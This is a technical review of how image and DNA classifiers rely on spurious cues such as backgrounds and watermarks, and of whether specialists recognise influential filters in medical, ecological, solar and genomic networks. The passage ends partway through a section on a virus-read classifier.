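Noise is an artificial way to hide a background. *Spuriosity Rankings* uses the variety that already exists among photographs. Most pictures of otters show water, for example, but a few show otters on land. To sort them, the method averages the activations of the class's spurious filters, after adjusting each for its usual level and spread:

spuriosity of an image = average of (activation − class mean) / (class standard deviation)

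The test then compares accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity in a class and the ten with the lowest. Across the 357 classes with a spurious filter, all 89 models tested were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate when the cue was absent.

The models mostly had trouble with the same classes. The gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, and they varied about three times as much between classes as between models. This suggests that the training photographs matter more than the design of the network. It also partly addresses the concern about adversarial training, because spurious filters found in one unusual network predicted where ordinary networks would fail.

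The missing background may not explain the whole gap. An otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or further from the camera, and sorting existing photographs cannot separate these causes. The noise test can, but its images are less natural. Both tests showed a loss, so backgrounds probably have some causal effect, though its size is uncertain.

In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious cue was present. The largest drop was for "car wheel", where accuracy was 54 points lower on pictures with a lot of bodywork. Many types of car have their own ImageNet classes, for which bodywork is a core feature. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels. In the five classes where accuracy dropped most with the cue, 80% of the pictures with the strongest cue contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with the weakest.

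Features that are spurious for one class are often core for another, as was the case for 63.8% of the spurious features. For example, one filter responds to flowers, so it is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". It therefore makes little sense to call a filter spurious without saying for which class.

### Backgrounds that are enough by themselves

Neuhaus and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a spurious feature is harmful if it can produce the class label when the object is absent, as when a network labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird".

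They also looked for such features differently. For every training image of a class, they listed the contributions of all 2,048 last-layer filters to the class score. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the combinations of filters whose contributions varied most from one image to the next. The score can be rewritten as a sum over these combinations:

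logit = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈

Each α is the contribution of one combination, so researchers can rank and inspect combinations just as they would single filters.

This method catches cues that appear in only some of a class's images, which a short list of filters ranked by average contribution can miss. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one, so a filter for feeders would have a low average contribution. When Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the top five single filters for "hummingbird" in Singla and Feizi's network, the pictures were all much alike and none of the filters revealed the feeder. They later confirmed a harmful feature in each of 100 classes, including 46 in which Singla and Feizi's method had found nothing spurious.

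Two people identified 322 spurious combinations in 233 classes. To show that such features do harm, Neuhaus and colleagues searched a collection of nine million photographs for pictures with the cue but not the object. Four CNNs, three of them ordinary, labelled graffiti as "freight car", eucalyptus leaves as "koala", and feeders as "hummingbird", even when bees were sitting on the feeders.

These examples are real photographs with clear errors, which makes them more persuasive than losses caused by noise. But the researchers chose pictures on which all four networks made the same mistake, so the examples do not show how often it happens.

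Some of the mistakes are more excusable than others. ImageNet's thousand classes do not include bird feeders, so "hummingbird" is a reasonable choice for a network that has to pick one of them. Mislabelling bees and fountains is less excusable because both have their own classes. Networks labelled many fountains "fireboat" because jets of water are more common in the training pictures of fireboats than in those of fountains.

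A larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, does include bird feeders and eucalyptus. Neuhaus and colleagues used it to test whether more labels would help. They scored networks on how reliably they give a higher class probability to a real example than to a picture with only the cue, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. A CNN called ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on the thousand classes alone and 0.910 when first trained on the larger set. The larger set also has many more pictures, so the extra labels may not explain the whole improvement. Even after this extra training, storefronts still strongly influenced the "bookshop" class.

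### Watermarks, source tags and padding

Researchers call a network that relies on an artefact a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was reading the faces of the people who questioned it.

The best-documented artefact in ImageNet is a Chinese watermark across the middle of many pictures of cartons. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that a widely used VGG-16 relies on it to predict "carton". The same pictures often have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner, but the network probably never learned to use these, because the standard preparation of ImageNet pictures crops off the edges.

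Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, traced the watermark to individual filters. They printed seven random characters, in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or in digits, on copies of 998 ImageNet pictures. They then measured how well each last-layer filter and each class score in 20 networks separated the marked pictures from the originals. In DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, several filters separated the pictures with Chinese watermarks from the originals almost perfectly, with scores above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

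The effect extended to many classes besides cartons. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters, and the classes affected across the networks included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". With the other scripts, the most sensitive classes were those such as "web site" and "book jacket", where it makes sense to detect text. People can recognise the feature that a Chinese-character filter encodes, but detecting that feature doesn't help to identify a broom.

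These scores measure detection but not influence on the networks' answers. However, Bykov and colleagues cite an earlier result that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6%, so the watermarks affect the networks' answers as well as their filters.

A network can learn an artefact that appears in few of a class's training pictures. Only 90 of the 1,300 training pictures of Granny Smith apples have a watermark, most of them from the picture agency iStockphoto. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a method that changes a picture slightly to make a chosen class more probable. When the class was "granny smith", the changes included something like text. For "white shark", they included the bars of a cage, since divers photograph sharks from cages, and for "tench", a fish, human fingers.

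The padding around aeroplane pictures is better evidence about CNNs than the tagged horse pictures, which Szandała and Maciejewski wrongly describe as a CNN case. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heat maps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing that their CNN used the padding. They found out only when a program grouped similar heat maps. Changing how they padded the pictures then strongly affected the network's output, but they did not identify the filters responsible.

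### Is using context a mistake?

The strength of water as evidence for a boat depends on how much more often it appears in boat photographs than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of boat photographs show water and 10% of other photographs do. Water then multiplies the odds of a boat by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its absence multiplies them by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. If a clearly visible hull multiplies the odds by 1,000, a boat on a trailer with no water in view still raises them by a factor of 1,000/9, or about 111. A classifier can therefore use water as evidence and still recognise a boat on land.

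Relying on water causes errors if the classifier gives it too much weight, or if someone uses the classifier where the percentages are different. In a boatyard, perhaps 10% of the pictures with boats show water, and so do 10% of those without. Water is then no evidence either way, and a network that still divides the odds of a boat by nine whenever water is missing will overlook some boats, even though the same water filter can help on holiday photographs.

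Singla and colleagues point out that the flame in a picture of a burning match can be so bright that it hides the matchstick. They labelled the flame as spurious, but it would be unreasonable to want a network to ignore it.

The location of the evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. Szandała and Maciejewski measured how much of a heat map fell inside a box that software had drawn around the main object. For a VGG-11 classifying pictures of valleys, the share was only 8%, because the software had drawn boxes around things such as a person standing in the valley. The network was right to use the area outside the box, which showed the valley itself.

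For the black and gold garden spider, the share was 11%, and most of the rest was on the web. A web is good evidence of a spider but much weaker evidence of a particular species. When the researchers pasted a deer's head onto a picture of a web, the network labelled the result a black and gold garden spider. It had previously labelled the head an antelope, so the web outweighed the head in this one composite picture.

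Neuhaus and colleagues sensibly accept context as a hint and treat it as a fault only when it produces the label without the object. It should also count as a fault when a network misses an object it would otherwise recognise because the usual background is absent. By these standards, the network errs when it fails to recognise nearly half of the drakes after the water becomes noisy, with the duck still in plain view, but having a water filter among the top contributors to "drake" is acceptable in itself.

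### Do newer models still rely on backgrounds?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly study transformers and models that combine images with text, and they measure the effect of regions or cues instead of ranking filters. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) divided each ImageNet picture into 196 patches and removed them one at a time. A transformer can process the remaining patches on their own, so the gap doesn't have to be filled with noise or a black square. They measured each patch's influence by how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell when that patch was removed.

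They then compared patches outside the box around the object with patches inside it, in two ways:

average index = (average influence outside) / (average influence inside)

maximum index = (highest influence outside) / (highest influence inside)

A value above 1 means the surroundings mattered more than the object. The maximum index is better at detecting a small artefact. If one patch with a watermark has an influence of 0.10 and the most influential patch on the object has 0.04, the maximum index is 2.5, even if no other patch outside the box has any influence.

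Kang and colleagues found that for many images in some ImageNet classes, several transformers relied strongly on something other than the object, such as watermarks or background artefacts. Networks with the same design differed considerably depending on how they were trained, a result that gives training methods a larger role than *Spuriosity Rankings* does. Removing one patch at a time probably understates the influence of broad backgrounds, because a lake that covers fifty patches is still visible when one is removed.

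It is less clear how CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, compares with other models. CLIP transformers not trained on ImageNet's labels were the most sensitive to spurious regions in the noise test by Singla and colleagues. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, CLIP did better on pictures without the usual cue than its accuracy on other pictures would predict. *SLANT* (2024) cites work in which CLIP, like a ResNet-50, relied on the carton watermark. How much a model appears to rely on backgrounds evidently depends on the test.

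In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures. A typical error is to say that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining brightly. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and people confirmed 194 of them. For each of these, the researchers generated pictures with and without the cue and kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

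On the 124 original questions, the models got between 15% and 38% right, while random guessing would have scored 41%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they got between 64% and 85%. The researchers had chosen the 124 questions because a strong model got them wrong, so the scores below chance are less alarming than they look. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and when the cue was present, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51%. The confirmed cases made up less than 2% of GPT-4o's errors, although GPT-4o may have missed others when it sorted the errors. All of these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

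More recent papers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that such models may rely on the background even when the object is missing or the picture contradicts it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) starts from the observation that networks readily learn misleading cues, and that correcting a network's reliance on one can make it rely more on another.

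## What do specialists see in the influential filters of medical and scientific networks?

Crowd workers can tell whether a heat map covers a duck or the water around it, but not whether a pale smudge in a breast X-ray is a sign of cancer. Labelling the filters of medical and scientific networks takes specialists, whose time is scarce, so the studies are small, and only a few chose the filters by influence.

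### The top filters of a mammogram classifier

The most direct medical evidence still comes from *DeepMiner*, published in 2018. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-152 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further on mammograms (breast X-rays) from 2,500 examinations. These came with outlines of the abnormal areas and radiologists' descriptions of them. The team cut the mammograms into overlapping patches and trained the network to sort these into normal, benign (abnormal but not cancerous) and malignant, using only these three labels and not the descriptions. On new patches, the network separated malignant ones from the rest with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

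The last layer has 2,048 filters, too many for specialists to label. Wu and colleagues therefore measured each filter's influence on each decision and kept the 20 filters per class that were most often influential. They calculated influence by multiplying the filter's maximum activation by its class weight. In lists of the eight most influential filters for each test image, these 20 make up 59% of the entries for the normal class, 70% for benign and 76% for malignant.

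A radiologist and a medical physicist who specialised in mammography then examined the 60 filters. For each one, they looked at dozens of the patches that activated it most, with the active area marked, and could call up the whole mammogram around any patch. They recorded whether the patches showed anything recognisable, what it was, and how it related to breast cancer. For 45 of the 60 filters, at least one expert named a medical phenomenon.

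Many of these names match terms in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary in which radiologists describe mammograms. It covers masses and their edges, calcifications (specks of calcium) and associated features such as distorted tissue. Wu and colleagues give five examples:

| Expert's label | BI-RADS category | Usually suggests |
|---|---|---|
| edge of a mass with circumscribed (well-defined) margins | mass, associated features | benign |
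| masses with smooth edges | mass | benign |
| spiculation (lines radiating from a mass) | associated features | malignant |
| malignant pleomorphic calcifications (specks of varied shape) | calcification | malignant |
| benign vascular calcifications (calcium in blood vessels) | calcification | benign |

Specialists can name the features that activate these filters, and would use those features to make a diagnosis. The network also learned to distinguish harmless calcifications from dangerous ones, although no training label referred to calcification.

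### How much the 45 labels show

The figure of 45 is based on a generous rule that counted a filter if even one expert labelled it. If the two experts had each recognised only half of the filters, and agreed no more often than chance, at least one of them would have recognised 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75% of the filters, which is 45 out of 60. They may have done much better than that, but we can't tell from the combined figure.

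They also did not label any uninfluential filters for comparison, whereas Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues labelled every filter in the AlexNet layer they studied. Three quarters of the other 1,988 filters in the ResNet-152 might be recognisable too, in which case a filter's influence in this network would be unrelated to whether people recognise what it encodes.

The ranking may have favoured filters that are easy to name, because maximum activation favours small, sharp patterns such as calcifications. A filter for the diffuse texture of dense breast tissue could contribute more to the score and still be left off the list.

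The 15 filters without a label are among the most influential in the network. They may respond to mixtures with no medical meaning, or to real signs that radiologists have not yet described. Wu and colleagues hope that their method will reveal new signs of diseases that doctors understand less well than breast cancer. Confirming a new sign would take further evidence, because an expert's failure to name a pattern doesn't show whether the pattern is useful.

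Wu and colleagues also compared the labels with the radiologists' original reports, using a text-similarity measure on which identical texts score 1. The label of the most influential filter scored 0.63 on average, and the labels of the top eight scored 0.53. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the labels score against other patients' reports. The measure also counts words as similar if they occur in similar contexts, as "benign" and "malignant" do.

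### A benign sign behind a false alarm

In one mammogram, the network predicted a malignant mass where there was only a benign one. The most influential filter for "malignant" was one the experts had labelled as a detector of calcified vessels, which are benign. It was active in the same place as the network's evidence for cancer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network detected something benign and then misclassified it.

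Other explanations are possible. The filter must have a positive weight for "malignant" to top the list, but it may have a larger one for "benign". In that case it reduced the lead of "malignant" over "benign", and other filters caused the false alarm. The label may also be incomplete. It came from the patches that activated the filter most, and a benign mass might activate the filter for a different reason. Comparing the filter's weights for the two classes and switching the filter off would help decide between these explanations, but Wu and colleagues report neither test.

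The network also made the opposite mistake, classifying a mammogram with a malignant calcification as benign. An expert had described the fifth most influential filter for "benign" as detecting masses with clusters of calcification, which the expert called "very suspicious". The filter was active just below the lesion.

A radiologist who read these labels would have good reason to doubt both answers, so the labels are useful even when the network is wrong. But in both cases, a filter responded to a sign that experts use and still raised the score for the wrong diagnosis. Naming a filter's pattern therefore does not show that the network uses the pattern as an expert would.

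### Mixed and irrelevant filters

An earlier study by largely the same group found less tidy filters. For *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) had three experts, all co-authors, label 134 filters from an AlexNet, a VGG-16, an Inception-v3 and a ResNet-152. The team chose some filters because the patches that activated them most were all or mostly cancerous, and others at random, rather than choosing them by influence.

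Many of the filters responded to a single known sign of breast cancer. Others responded to mixtures, such as masses together with calcifications, and some had no clear connection to the disease. One VGG-16 filter responded to the pectoral muscle, which any radiologist can name but which the researchers could not match to a BI-RADS category. Without a measure of influence, it is unclear whether the networks relied on that filter. The researchers also concluded that the networks use breast density to make predictions, but without such a measure, their evidence shows only that some filters respond to density.

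Mixed filters are one reason later researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, which Colin and colleagues used on transformers. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) applied one to Mammo-CLIP, which contains a CNN trained on pairs of mammograms and radiologists' reports. Nakka turned the 2,048 filters of the CNN's last layer into 16,384 features and ranked them by mean activation on images with suspicious calcifications. A high rank shows that a feature activates strongly on these images, but not that it influences the network's output. No specialist labelled the features, but the images came with outlines of the abnormal areas, which provide an indirect expert judgement.

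Seven of the top ten features were strongly active inside the outlines. Another responded to a background region and was active whether or not the image contained suspicious calcifications. Nakka treats this as evidence that the network partly relies on irrelevant features. However, a feature that is about equally active in both groups can do little to tell them apart, even though its high mean activation ranks it near the top.

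Nakka tested influence only for groups of features. Keeping just the top ten features for each class nearly restored the network's original performance in several cases, and removing more than ten made performance drop sharply. Nakka did not remove the background feature by itself, so how much it matters is unknown.

The match with the outlines is also less clear than "seven out of ten" suggests. Nakka scored it automatically as well, by drawing boxes around each feature's strongest activations and comparing them with the outlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top ten features averaged about 0.11 for calcifications and 0.17 for masses, although the calcification features had seemed to fit better by eye. Calcifications are tiny, so boxes around the strongest 5% of activations may be too big to match them.

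### Blood, palm plants and a single camera

Pathologists, who examine tissue under the microscope, have also identified some influential units that respond to things of doubtful relevance. In *Large scale tissue histopathology image classification, segmentation, and visualization*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2017) passed patches of colon tissue through a network similar to AlexNet. They trained a simple classifier on the 4,096 outputs of its last hidden layer and inspected the units with the largest weights. Weight is close to a measure of influence, but a unit with a large weight may seldom be active. The units are also not convolutional filters, because each draws on the whole patch.

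The top six units for "cancer" responded to cancerous glands and papillary (finger-like) shapes, which pathologists look for. Of the top six for "not cancer", three responded to normal glands or clusters of lymph cells, two to bleeding and one to fat. A pathologist can easily name blood and fat, but neither shows tissue is free of cancer.

In a second classifier, which sorted the cancers into subtypes, bleeding counted as evidence for one rare subtype. Xu and colleagues suggest there may be an undiscovered link between bleeding and that subtype. They had only 45 images of the subtype, so a coincidence in the image collection is at least as likely.

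*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a more recent pathology paper, has a better design for expert labelling but does not apply it to filters. Four pathologists independently labelled images that represented whole types of cancer, and they could answer that they were uncertain.

A clearer example of filters that respond to the setting comes from ecology. In *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) trained a VGG-16 to recognise 20 species in pictures from motion-triggered cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. For each species, they ranked the last layer's filters by mutual information, which measures how much a filter's response reduces the uncertainty about whether the picture shows that species. This measure differs from activation strength, and it doesn't show influence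 either, because the network may not use that information.

The top filter for porcupines responded to palm plants, the second to quills, and the third to bodies with faces. The top filter for the reedbuck, an antelope, responded to branching shapes, including tree limbs and horns. The fourth responded to almost identical patches of background, because a single camera had taken many of the reedbuck pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures also had filters for palms and quills, which suggests that the pictures matter more here than the network's design.

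The VGG-16 recognised 89% of the porcupines but only 54% of the reedbuck. Miao and colleagues divided the pictures at random into training and test sets, so both sets probably included pictures from the same cameras, and a filter that responds to palms would help equally in each. The network's high accuracy on porcupines therefore doesn't guarantee that it would recognise one in front of a new camera. The wildlife classifier that Beery and colleagues tested did much worse on pictures from new cameras.

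A network can use a valid feature that is not among the experts' criteria. Heat maps showed that the VGG-16 also used black spots between an impala's hind legs and belly. The descriptions trained observers use most often omit these spots, but they are part of the animal, and Miao and colleagues recommend them as a feature for future identification.

### Treating strong activation as importance

Some scientific papers call filters important merely because they are very active. In *Insightful classification of crystal structures using deep learning*, Ziletti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a small CNN to sort crystals into seven classes from simulated diffraction images, which show the pattern of bright spots a crystal produces when it scatters a beam. They showed the four most activated filters from each of three layers and called them the most important. They concluded that the network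 uses the same landmarks as a materials scientist, namely the spots and their arrangement.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment could hardly have produced a different one, because the images contain little except bright spots for a filter to detect. The last convolutional layer has only eight filters, so the top four make up half of it. Ziletti and colleagues did not switch any filters off or ask independent specialists to label them.

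*Deep-learning-based identification of odontogenic keratocysts in hematoxylin- and eosin-stained jaw cyst specimens* (2019) applies similar reasoning to a VGG16 that identifies a type of jaw cyst in microscope images. Between 60% and 70% of the 512 filters in the network's last convolutional layer gave no response. Some of the others were much more active for this type of cyst. The paper infers that these filters are important for recognising it, which may be true, but strong activation alone doesn't establish it.

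### Textures that people can measure but not name

Specialists sometimes can't interpret a filter by eye but can relate it to a precisely defined quantity. In *Deep learning in head & neck cancer outcome prediction*, Diamant, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019) trained a CNN on CT scans of tumours to predict whether the cancer would spread to distant parts of the body. It scored 0.88 on 106 patients it had not trained on, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers synthesised images for the filters of the last convolutional layer and analysed 64 filters whose images had stabilised. They did not select filters by influence. They report that people can tell the four displayed images apart but can't interpret them.

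They then measured the synthesised images with 94 standard formulas for texture. Many of the images had extreme values on one or more of three measures that an earlier study of the same patients had linked to the spread of the cancer. One of these is how much areas of uniform grey vary in size.

A pattern that looks meaningless may correspond to a feature researchers already use. The evidence for this is indirect, because a synthesised image can misrepresent how a filter responds to real scans. A more direct test would compare each filter's activations on the patients' tumours with the measured textures of those tumours.

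### Four filters for emerging sunspots

Dhuri and colleagues made a comparison of that kind in their 2020 study of the Sun, choosing the filters by influence. Sunspots appear where magnetic field from the Sun's interior breaks through the surface, and the researchers wanted to know whether maps of the surface field already look different a few hours earlier. They took about 180 regions where sunspots later emerged and about as many control regions where none did, and cut them into some 36,000 overlapping squares. They then trained a CNN with five convolutional layers to identify squares where a sunspot region was about to emerge. They had selected the regions knowing where sunspots would emerge, so this was not a real forecast.

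They measured the network's skill as

skill = (share of emerging squares flagged) − (share of other squares flagged)

A network that flags 90% of the emerging squares and 5% of the others has a skill of 85%, and random guessing has a skill of 0. The CNN had a skill of 84.6% about three hours before emergence and 43.3% a day before.

Its last layer had 256 filters, which the researchers reduced to four during training. At each step, they calculated every filter's contribution (maximum activation times weight) and combined the results as follows:

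net contribution = (sum over emerging squares correctly flagged) − (sum over other squares correctly left unflagged)

They kept the quarter of the filters with the highest values and the quarter with the lowest, removed the rest, and trained the network further before the next cut. Keeping both ends of the ranking preserves evidence both for and against emergence.

| Method, about three hours before emergence | Skill |
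|---|---|
| CNN with 256 filters in its last layer | 84.6% ± 6.4 |
| CNN reduced to four filters by contribution | 82.5% ± 4.5 |
| CNN with four filters from the start | 78.4% ± 6.6 |
| CNN reduced to four filters at random | 34.7% ± 28.9 |
| CNN with 256 filters, trained without polarity | 88.2% ± 4.8 |
| magnetic flux alone | 65.8% ± 4.5 |
| magnetic flux and dipole moment | 75.6% ± 3.3 |

(The margins are one standard deviation across five rounds of testing.)

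Choosing filters by contribution clearly worked better than choosing them at random. But the surviving filters kept changing as training went on, so they may differ from the top filters of the original network. A CNN with only four filters from the start also did well, which shows that the task doesn't need many.

Two of the four surviving filters raise the emergence score, and they raise it more as the total magnetic flux in the square (the amount of field regardless of its direction) increases. Their feature maps are strongest where the field is strong, and they follow the edges of magnetic regions. The other two filters lower the score, and they lower it more as the flux increases. The contributions of all four filters thus vary with a quantity that solar physicists know well. The physicists who ran the study made this comparison themselves, and solar physics has no standard list of early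 signs to check it against, unlike mammography, which has BI-RADS, and genetics, which has catalogues of protein binding sites.

The network's output tends to be highest for squares with a medium amount of flux and low for those with very little or very much, a pattern that none of the four filters produces alone. Dhuri and colleagues investigated this with artificial maps of two round magnetic areas of opposite polarity. As they enlarged the areas, the positive contributions grew until the radius reached about 30,000 kilometres and then levelled off, while the negative ones kept growing. With invented numbers, the positive filters might add 4, 8 and 8 for a small, a medium and a large area, and the negative filters might subtract 2, 5 and 11. The totals are 2, 3 and −3, so the network favours the medium size, which labelling the filters one by one would not reveal.

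The size at which the output collapsed also changed with the number of layers in the network. Dhuri and colleagues therefore attribute that size to the network's design, so it is not evidence about the physics of the Sun.

A solar physicist would expect the network to detect two poles, because sunspot regions usually have two areas of opposite polarity. When the researchers averaged all the emerging regions, a faint pair of poles was visible up to a day in advance, but they could not show that the network uses this pattern. A new network trained on maps of magnetic field strength alone, without polarity, did about as well as the original. The task therefore doesn't require polarity, although the original network may still use it.

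Flux alone leaves about 19 percentage points of the network's skill unexplained. Adding the dipole moment, which measures how strongly the two polarities are separated, narrows the gap to nine points. Dhuri and colleagues consider that result comparable to the network's, given the margins of error. But calculating the dipole moment requires the polarity, and the network trained without polarity scored 88.2%, so some other property of the maps must be useful. Even among squares with similar flux, the original network gave higher probabilities to those where sunspots later emerged, which supports this conclusion.

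Comparing a network with a simple model built from named quantities is a helpful check in other fields too. Spielman and Zwolak report that, for solitons in ultracold gas, a transparent model that uses physical features of the images can match or outperform a CNN. The CNN's accuracy therefore gives no reason to suspect that it has found a useful pattern physicists have overlooked, though it may still rely on flaws in the images.

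For sunspots, Dhuri and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be in the size, strength and shape of small magnetic areas, or in the large convection cells on the Sun's surface, because magnetic field collects along their borders. They did not establish which of these the network uses.

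## In networks that read DNA, do influential filters match known binding sites?

Networks that read DNA allow a cleaner test than networks that read medical scans or maps of the Sun. Proteins called transcription factors help to switch genes on and off by binding to DNA, and each one tends to bind to a short pattern of letters called a motif. Public catalogues such as CIS-BP and JASPAR list the motifs that experiments have found for many of these proteins. A computer can therefore compare the filters with expert knowledge that was recorded before anyone looked at the network.

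### From a filter to a motif

A DNA sequence is a string made up of the letters A, C, G and T. A CNN receives it as a grid with four rows, one for each of these letters. Each column has a 1 in the row of the letter at that position and 0 in the other rows. A first-layer filter that spans 19 positions is a table of 4 × 19 = 76 weights, and it adds up the 19 weights that correspond to the letters beneath it. Geneticists have long used similar tables to describe binding sites. Only first-layer filters can be read directly as such tables, because later filters receive feature maps instead of letters.

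Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, looked up each filter in three steps:

1. Run new sequences through the network and collect every stretch that activates the filter to more than half of its maximum.
2. Line up these stretches and count how often each letter occurs at each position.
3. Use a program called TomTom to compare the resulting table of frequencies with every motif in CIS-BP.

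They set the threshold for a match so that about a tenth of the accepted matches would be due to chance.

The table of frequencies also shows how specific a filter is. If all four letters are equally common in the genome, the information at one position, in bits, is

information = 2 + Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of each letter. A position where every stretch has an A carries 2 bits. One with C in half of the stretches and G in the other half carries 1 bit, and one where all four letters are equally common carries none. A filter with a high total responds to a particular sequence, and a filter with a low total responds to many different ones.

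### What Basset's filters matched

Basset is a CNN that predicts whether a stretch of 600 letters is accessible, meaning that proteins can reach it, in each of 164 types of human cell. Its average score was 0.895, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.780 for an earlier method. The first layer has 300 filters. To measure a filter's influence, Kelley and colleagues held its output at its mean, recorded how the prediction for each cell type changed, and added up the squares:

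influence = Σ (change in the prediction for each cell type)²

Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. It also gives more weight to filters with a large effect on a few cell types. A change of 0.1 in one cell type adds 0.01, while changes of 0.01 in ten cell types add 0.001 altogether.

Of the 300 filters, 45% matched a known motif. The most predictive protein across all cell types was CTCF, which shapes how the genome folds. Twelve filters covered overlapping parts and variants of its 19-letter binding site. Because these filters overlap, switching them off one at a time may understate their combined influence. Four more filters represented AP-1, a group of proteins that was also highly influential.

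The cell types whose predictions a filter influenced also made biological sense. Filters that matched TP63, GRHL1 and KLF proteins, which regulate the development of epithelial tissue, influenced the predictions for various epithelial cells. The training data did not include information about which proteins matter in which tissue, so this pattern supports the filters' labels independently of the catalogue.

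Many of the unmatched filters covered too little of a known motif for a significant match. Others measured sequence composition. One detected CpG pairs (a C followed by a G), which are well studied and which cells can mark chemically. Others responded to runs of A and T, or to Cs and Gs that were not next to each other. Some of these composition filters were influential. A geneticist can easily name what they detect, so a filter can be recognisable without matching a catalogue of binding sites.

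Kelley and colleagues plotted the influence of all 300 filters in Basset, but they did not report a number comparing the influence of matched and unmatched filters. Their results show that some influential filters match known binding sites and others do not, but they do not establish a link between influence and recognisability like the one the AlexNet study found.

### Match rates in later networks

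Other networks have had far fewer matches. Wesolowska-Andersen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, trained 1,000 CNNs to predict 30 features of the DNA in islets, the clusters of pancreatic cells that help control blood sugar. On average, only 29 of a network's 320 first-layer filters matched a known motif, while 177 were "informative for predictions".

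The 177 filters counted as informative were those whose activation varied at all. Later layers can ignore a filter that varies, so the number that are influential may be much lower. The other 143 filters gave a constant output, so they could not have distinguished any sequences. Leaving them out raises the match rate from 9% to about 16%.

The matches look sound, because the same motifs appeared in many networks. Of the 1,000 networks, 838 had a filter for the FOXA1 motif and 833 had one for CTCF. More than half also had a filter for RFX6, a protein important to the pancreas, although the training data included no measurements of where RFX6 binds.

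Pei, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model*, trained two networks with Basset's settings on a much larger dataset and measured influence in the same way. In one network, 108 of the 300 filters matched a known motif, and in the other, 113 of 300 did. Many unmatched filters had high influence scores.

They also checked the labels against a separate kind of data, gene activity. If a filter detects the binding site of a certain protein, it should matter most in tissues where the gene for that protein is most active. The correlation between a filter's influence and the gene's activity was 0.66 for a filter that matched HNF4G and 0.59 for one that matched HNF1A. These are selected examples, but across all 108 matched filters in the first network, the correlations were higher for close matches than for doubtful ones.

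Novakovsky, Saraswat and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically relevant transfer learning improves transcription factor binding prediction*, matched 55% of the first-layer filters in a CNN that predicts the binding of 50 proteins to known motifs. When they trained the network further on HNF4A, a protein outside the 50, four filters changed to resemble HNF4A's motifs. When they froze the convolutional layers so that no filter could change, predictions got worse, especially for proteins that were new to the network. This is some evidence that the network benefits from filters that match the right motif, although freezing the layers also prevents every other change in them.

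### Four explanations for an unmatched filter

Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues and Pei and colleagues suggest that their unmatched filters detect motifs missing from the catalogues. But an influential filter without a match could instead respond to part of a known motif, the composition of the surrounding DNA, or an artefact.

A filter for an undiscovered motif should have a high information content, as several of Basset's unmatched filters did. It should also reappear when researchers retrain the network from different random weights. Inserting the pattern into random DNA should change the network's prediction. The comparison with gene activity could suggest which protein is involved, but only a laboratory experiment can confirm that the protein binds there.

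If two filters each match one half of a binding site, they should often respond at positions as far apart as the two halves are. Switching off both filters should remove most of the network's response to the complete site. A filter in the next layer may also respond to the whole motif.

Composition is harder to judge because it can be real evidence. Kelley and colleagues inserted the AP-1 motif, TGASTCA (where S is C or G), into random sequences and found that it alone was not enough for a high prediction. Runs of A and T in the surrounding hundred or so letters lowered the prediction, and single neighbouring letters also affected it. For one type of breast cell, the prediction averaged 0.49 with favourable neighbours, 0.25 with a T just before the motif, and 0.10 with a T before it and an A after it.

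Runs of A narrow a groove in the DNA helix, which may physically explain at least part of this effect. However, accessible DNA tends to contain more G and C than other DNA, and a network could use that difference as a shortcut. Testing the network on accessible and inaccessible stretches with the same proportion of G and C would show how much of its accuracy depends on the shortcut.

### A filter for missing letters

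The clearest example of an artefact comes from a CNN that classifies viruses. Bartoszewicz, Seidel and Renard trained it to predict whether a read, a sequence fragment about 250 letters long, comes from a virus that infects humans (*Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data*, 2021). Its accuracy was 89.9% on pairs of reads from the same virus.

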